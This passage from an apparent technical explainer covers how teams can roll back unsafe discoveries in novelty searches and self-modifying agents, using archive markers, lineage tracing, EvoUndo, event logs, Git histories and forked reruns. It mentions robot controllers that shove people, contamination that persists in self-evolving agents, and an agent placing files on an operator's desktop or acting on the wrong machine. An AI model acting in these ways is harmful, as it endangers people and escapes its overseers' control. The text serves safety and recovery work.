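(0.00 + 0.01 + 0.01)/3 ≈ 0.007.

Reviewers then find that the three behaviours around 0.51 are unsafe and delete them. The nearest neighbours of a new candidate at 0.51 are now 0.80, 0.20 and 0.10, so it scores

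(0.29 + 0.31 + 0.41)/3 ≈ 0.337,

which is about 50 times as much. The deletion also changes which candidates the search prefers. A harmless candidate at 0.15 scores 0.15 before the deletion and 0.25 after it. The search used to favour the harmless candidate by a wide margin, and now it favours the unsafe one.

Archives that lose old entries to a size limit show a similar effect in practice. In *BR-NS*, Salehi and colleagues ran novelty search on a simulated four-legged robot in a maze, with limits of 2,000, 4,000 and 6,000 stored behaviours. They took populations from early in the run and calculated their novelty scores at later points in the search. With all three limits, the scores fell and then rose again, sometimes above their starting values. The effect seemed smaller with larger archives, though they ran each version only three times. No one was deleting entries for safety, but the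 novelty score depends only on which entries remain.

Repeated mass deletion may even make a search better at filling the gaps it leaves. Lehman and Miikkulainen (2015), in *Extinction Events Can Accelerate Evolution*, evolved controllers for a wheeled robot and a two-legged one. Each square of ground where a robot could end up counted as a separate niche. In some runs, they wiped out all but five randomly chosen niches every 300, 600 or 900 generations. Lineages that spread quickly through the niches were more likely to have a member in one of the five spared niches. By the end of these runs, mutations of the robots produced a wider range of behaviours than in runs without extinctions, and each recovery was more diverse than the last.

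A safety team would delete far fewer entries and wouldn't choose them at random, so the effect would probably be weaker. But a team that keeps emptying the same cells and changes nothing else may select for lineages that are good at refilling them.

### Keeping a marker

The team can avoid much of this by keeping the deleted candidate's descriptor as a marker. The search still counts the marker when it measures novelty, but it can't use the candidate as a parent. The team can move the runnable design to restricted storage. With markers at 0.50, 0.51 and 0.52, a new candidate at 0.51 still gets a novelty score of 0.007.

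A single marker lowers the novelty score much less. If the team keeps only the one at 0.51, the three smallest distances are 0, 0.29 and 0.31, and the score is 0.20. The team should therefore keep at least k markers close to the unsafe behaviour, and it has to exempt them from any rule that removes entries at random or when the archive is full.

Even then, markers only discourage a return. Many novelty searches keep the highest-scoring candidates of each generation, so a candidate's chances depend on how its score compares with the others. Those other scores also fall as the archive fills up, which happened in the spiral experiments. A marker also has the same effect on safe and unsafe candidates with the same descriptor. A harmless candidate at 0.51 gets the same low score as an unsafe one at 0.51, while an unsafe candidate at 0.30 scores 0.17.

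In MAP-Elites, a marker could close the whole cell, which would have the same drawbacks as forbidding any other cell. Alternatively, the team could attach a test for the fault to the marker and run it on every new candidate for that cell. If a good test exists, this option is better because controllers without the fault can then refill the cell.

### Contamination beyond direct descent

To delete a candidate's descendants, the team has to identify them. Many searches use crossover, which combines two parents, so a candidate may inherit a fault from either. Crossover can also help to refill empty cells. *Extinctions in Heterogeneous Environments and the Evolution of Modularity* describes simulated populations that each evolved under a different local goal. When a niche became empty, combining genomes from different populations was the main way of adapting to it. A search can therefore rediscover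 a deleted candidate using material from lineages that look unrelated to it.

Parent links also miss ideas that a language model copies from other programs in its prompt or from a memory that all the agents share.

Suppose a language model writes the delivery robot's control programs. The search has produced 12 of them, and program 2 was the first to shove people. In this family graph, solid lines lead from parent to child and dotted arrows show other influences:

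```
1 --+-- 2* --+-- 4 ---- 7
    |        |
    |        +-- 5
    |            |
    +-- 3 ---+---+
             |
             +-- 6 --+-- 8 ---- 9
             |       |
             |       +-- 10 --- 11
             |
             +-- 12

4 ...> 8    the prompt for program 8 included program 4
7 ...> 10   the model read a note about program 7
            before it wrote program 10
```

Program 5 combines programs 2 and 3, and the record lists 3 as its main parent. The number of programs the team must remove depends on which links it can follow.

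| Links the team follows | Programs it finds | Total |
|---|---|---|
| None | 2 | 1 |
| Main parents | 2, 4, 7 | 3 |
| All parents | 2, 4, 5, 7 | 4 |
| All parents and prompts | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9 | 6 |
| All parents, prompts and shared memory | 2, 4, 5, 7, 8, 9, 10, 11 | 8 |

Following only the main parents would leave five suspect programs in the archive. But a link shows only that a program could have inherited the fault. Program 5, for example, might have inherited its steering from program 2 and its handling of people from program 3. If the team has a reliable test for shoving, it can test all eight programs and keep those that pass. Otherwise it has to delete all eight to be safe.

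In a longer search, the links through prompts multiply quickly. Suppose each new program has one parent and four other programs in its prompt, all drawn at random from the archive. If a share f of the archive has some link to a fault, the chance that a new program gets one too is

1 − (1 − f)⁵,

which is about 5 per cent when f is 1 per cent and 41 per cent when f is 10 per cent. Start with 1,000 programs, of which 10 have a link. By the time the archive has grown to 4,000 programs, following parents alone would lead to about 40 of them, and following prompts as well would lead to about 1,800. Most of those 1,800 have probably copied nothing harmful, but the graph no longer narrows the search much. Restoring a snapshot may then take less work than checking them.

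*Safety in Self-Evolving Agents* (Chen, Feng and colleagues, 2026), a survey of 683 papers, argues that any claim of recovery covers only the descendants that someone has found. It recommends checking the original entry as well as summaries, search indices, workflow rules, skills, permissions, cached plans and shared files. It also advises quarantining the suspect material and recording its lineage before deleting anything, because deletion can destroy the evidence that leads to other copies.

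The survey found little evidence on repairing descendants. Chen and colleagues describe SafeEvolve, a system that retires skills after they lead to unsafe behaviour. In its tests, agents never retrieved a retired skill again, but the tests didn't cover other material that the agents had derived from those skills. *Reflections on Trusting Trust, Revisited* (Roesner and Kohno, 2026) found that contamination in self-modifying coding agents often persists after the agents evolve further on clean tasks.

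### Undoing a single change

Until recently, hardly anyone had measured recovery from corruption. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of agents with persistent memory, found that only 27 of 435 works offered any form of rollback. None of them reported how often recovery succeeded or what resources it required.

Sah, Jain and colleagues (2026), in *EvoUndo*, measured how often an agent can undo changes to its own harness, the code and settings around its language model. Their method makes recovery a condition for accepting a change:

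1. Before the change, save the values it will overwrite and note which of them existed.
2. Make the change.
3. Run a recovery program and check whether it restores the original state.
4. Repeat this from other starting states, and accept the change only if recovery works in nearly all of them.

Saving the old values is necessary because a change can destroy the information needed to reverse it. Suppose an agent raises a time limit from 30 to 60 seconds. The new settings contain only the 60, so nobody could work out the old value from them. If there had been no time limit before the change, the recovery program would have to delete the setting. A recovery program that always writes 30 would work only if the limit was originally 30, so the method tries several starting states.

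Many useful changes are hard to reverse by default, but better tools make most of them reversible. A language model proposed changes for 600 tasks, and 478 of them improved the harness. Of those 478, 197 (41 per cent) failed the recovery test. The recovery programs could at first use only a small set of commands, which covered settings, prompts, tools and the choice of model, so they could not, for example, restore a file or put a list of processing steps back in order. The model repaired none of the 197 with those commands, even after general feedback about what had gone wrong. It repaired 180 when it had a larger set of commands, which brought the number of recoverable improvements to 461 of 478.

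Stricter checks were more reliable but rejected more recovery programs. On 300 new tasks, Sah and colleagues raised the number of starting states used to check each program from 2 to 20. The rate of false positives (programs that passed this check but failed the final one) fell from 16.8 per cent to zero. The share of tasks with a successful recovery also fell, from 49.7 to 35.0 per cent.

A harder test compared EvoUndo with simpler methods. An agent made one change and later a second, legitimate one, and the recovery method had to undo the first without affecting the second. A full snapshot restores the whole harness, while a scoped snapshot restores only the values that the first change affected. The table gives the number of successes in 300 tasks.

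| Method | Second change in a different part of the harness | Second change in the same part |
|---|---|---|
| Full snapshot | 0 | 0 |
| Scoped snapshot | 300 | 159 |
| EvoUndo | 243 | 131 |

The full snapshot failed every time because it also erased the second change. All the methods had difficulty when both changes were in the same part. For instance, if each change adds a step to the same list, restoring the old list removes both steps. EvoUndo never succeeded where the scoped snapshot failed. Sah and colleagues suggest that EvoUndo would be more useful where software can't simply copy the old values back, but they haven't shown this.

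An archive of agents should save what each edit overwrites, so that a later targeted repair can preserve other work. But these experiments used a simulated harness and tested recovery within one agent. They didn't include outside services or show how to find other agents that have copied the change.

### Event logs and version histories

Another approach is to keep an event-sourced log, from which software can rebuild any earlier state. *The Log is the Agent* describes ActiveGraph, a system that records every change, including changes to the agent's own rules, in a log that only grows. To return to an earlier point, the software replays the entries up to that point. It reuses the language model's stored replies instead of calling the model again, so it rebuilds the same state every time.

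The team can then fork the run just before the bad change and continue without it. If a run has 200 steps and the fork is at step 150, only steps 150 onwards need new calls to the model. As with a full snapshot, the fork leaves out any good work that came after the bad change, unless the new run happens to repeat it.

The paper demonstrates replay on a run with 671 events, including 103 language-model calls and 48 tool calls. All the replies came from recorded data, and a second run produced an identical log. This is good evidence that replay works in a small offline example. The paper proposes using it to undo an agent's changes to itself but doesn't test that. Very long runs would be slow to restore because the software replays the log from the beginning.

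Version histories have a longer record of practical use. *Ouroboros* (Razzhigaev, Gritsaev and colleagues, 2026) describes a coding agent that edits its own code and stores each accepted edit in Git, the program most software developers use to keep old versions. Other models review each edit before it is accepted. A supervisor outside the agent's code can stop the agent, and a separate recovery path can restore an earlier reviewed version. One copy of the agent, called Hope, added 1,085 edits to its own code in 161 days while it talked with people online.

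The system also has a rescue mechanism for work that Git hasn't stored yet. It activated once in practice, after nearly all the uncommitted files were deleted, but Razzhigaev and colleagues give no success rate for rollbacks. EvoUndo and the two kinds of snapshot are therefore the only recovery methods here with measured success rates.

In Ouroboros, restoring an earlier reviewed version requires no new review. That saves time in an emergency, but an old approval can be out of date, as in the permission experiment. If there is time, the team should run its current tests on the old version before restarting it.

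### Why a rerun may diverge

After restoring a snapshot, a team will usually want to continue the search, but the new run may differ greatly from the old one. Replaying a log reproduces the old run because it uses stored replies, whereas a continued search needs new ones. Even with the same random seed and a perfectly repeatable simulator, the deletion changes the run. MAP-Elites picks parents at random from the filled cells, so with 399 filled cells instead of 400, the same random numbers will soon pick different parents. Their offspring then change the archive that later parents come from.

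Ecoffet and colleagues proposed, but did not run, an experiment in which a team runs a search for a fixed time, forks it into several copies with different random seeds and measures how far apart the copies end up. Forks could also help a team decide how far back to roll a search. Suppose a fault returns in most forks from evaluation 400,000 but in few from evaluation 300,000. Something that entered the search between those points probably makes the fault likely, so the team should restore the search from evaluation 300,000.

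Biologists have run an experiment of this kind with bacteria. *Replaying Evolution to Test the Cause of Extinction of One Ecotype* (Turner, Blount and Lenski, 2015) studied a laboratory population of *E. coli* in which one type had evolved to feed on citrate. It lived for more than 10,000 generations alongside a type that couldn't use citrate, which then died out between generations 43,500 and 44,000. The researchers thought the citrate eaters had evolved to outcompete the other type.

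Because the laboratory had frozen samples during the experiment, the researchers could restart evolution 20 times from generation 43,500 and 20 times from generation 40,000, running each restart for 500 generations. They expected the extinction to happen again in most or all of the runs from the later sample. It didn't happen in any of the 40 runs, and they concluded that a rare accident had caused the original extinction.

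The same statistics apply to search algorithms as to bacteria. If a fault does not return in any of 20 forks, the team can be 95 per cent confident only that its chance of returning is below about 14 per cent per run. If the fault has a 30 per cent chance of returning in each run, the team needs nine reruns to bring the chance of missing it below 5 per cent.

Turner and colleagues also reintroduced the lost type at about 0.001 per cent of the population. It multiplied roughly 1,000-fold in a week, even among bacteria taken from after the extinction. The conditions that had supported it were still there. A deleted discovery might likewise spread again from one overlooked copy if the search still rewards whatever made it successful.

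### Effects outside the archive

Restoring an archive does not undo effects that have already left the computer. Razzhigaev and colleagues report several minor effects of this kind. In some early test runs, Ouroboros could put files on the operator's real desktop. In others, a virtual machine got a new address after a reset, but the software kept using the old one, so it could act on the wrong machine. Restoring an earlier version of the code would not have removed the files or reversed any actions on the wrong machine. Hope also sometimes sent people the same message twice. The agent fixed the cause, but people had already received the duplicates.

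For effects like these, the team needs a record of every outside action, with its time and recipient. It can then delete stray files, cancel orders and replace exposed passwords. Where it can't reverse an action, it can only compensate, for example by refunding a payment or sending a correction. If the delivery robot has injured someone, the team can pay for treatment and withdraw every robot with the same controller.

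Knowledge is even harder to withdraw. Ecoffet and colleagues imagine a society whose scientists share every finding without restriction. It would progress rapidly but might also spread better methods of causing harm, such as biological or nuclear weapons. A team that publishes a dangerous design can delete its own copy but not the copies other people have made. Even someone who kept no copy may remember the main idea and could use it to recreate the design.

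Some products can also spread without further human help. Ecoffet and colleagues mention "killer bees", the unintended result of an attempt to increase honey production. Even a perfect pedigree of every bee would not have let the breeders recall the ones that had escaped.

A search can avoid some of these problems by delaying its outside actions. *Always-On Agents* describes a design that treats the steps of a task as a single transaction, records their effects and can cancel a half-finished task. Software can hold an email in a queue or make changes to a copy of a database until the task has passed its checks. This works as long as the effects stay in systems the team controls. The checks have to come before the search sends a message, publishes a design or moves a robot.
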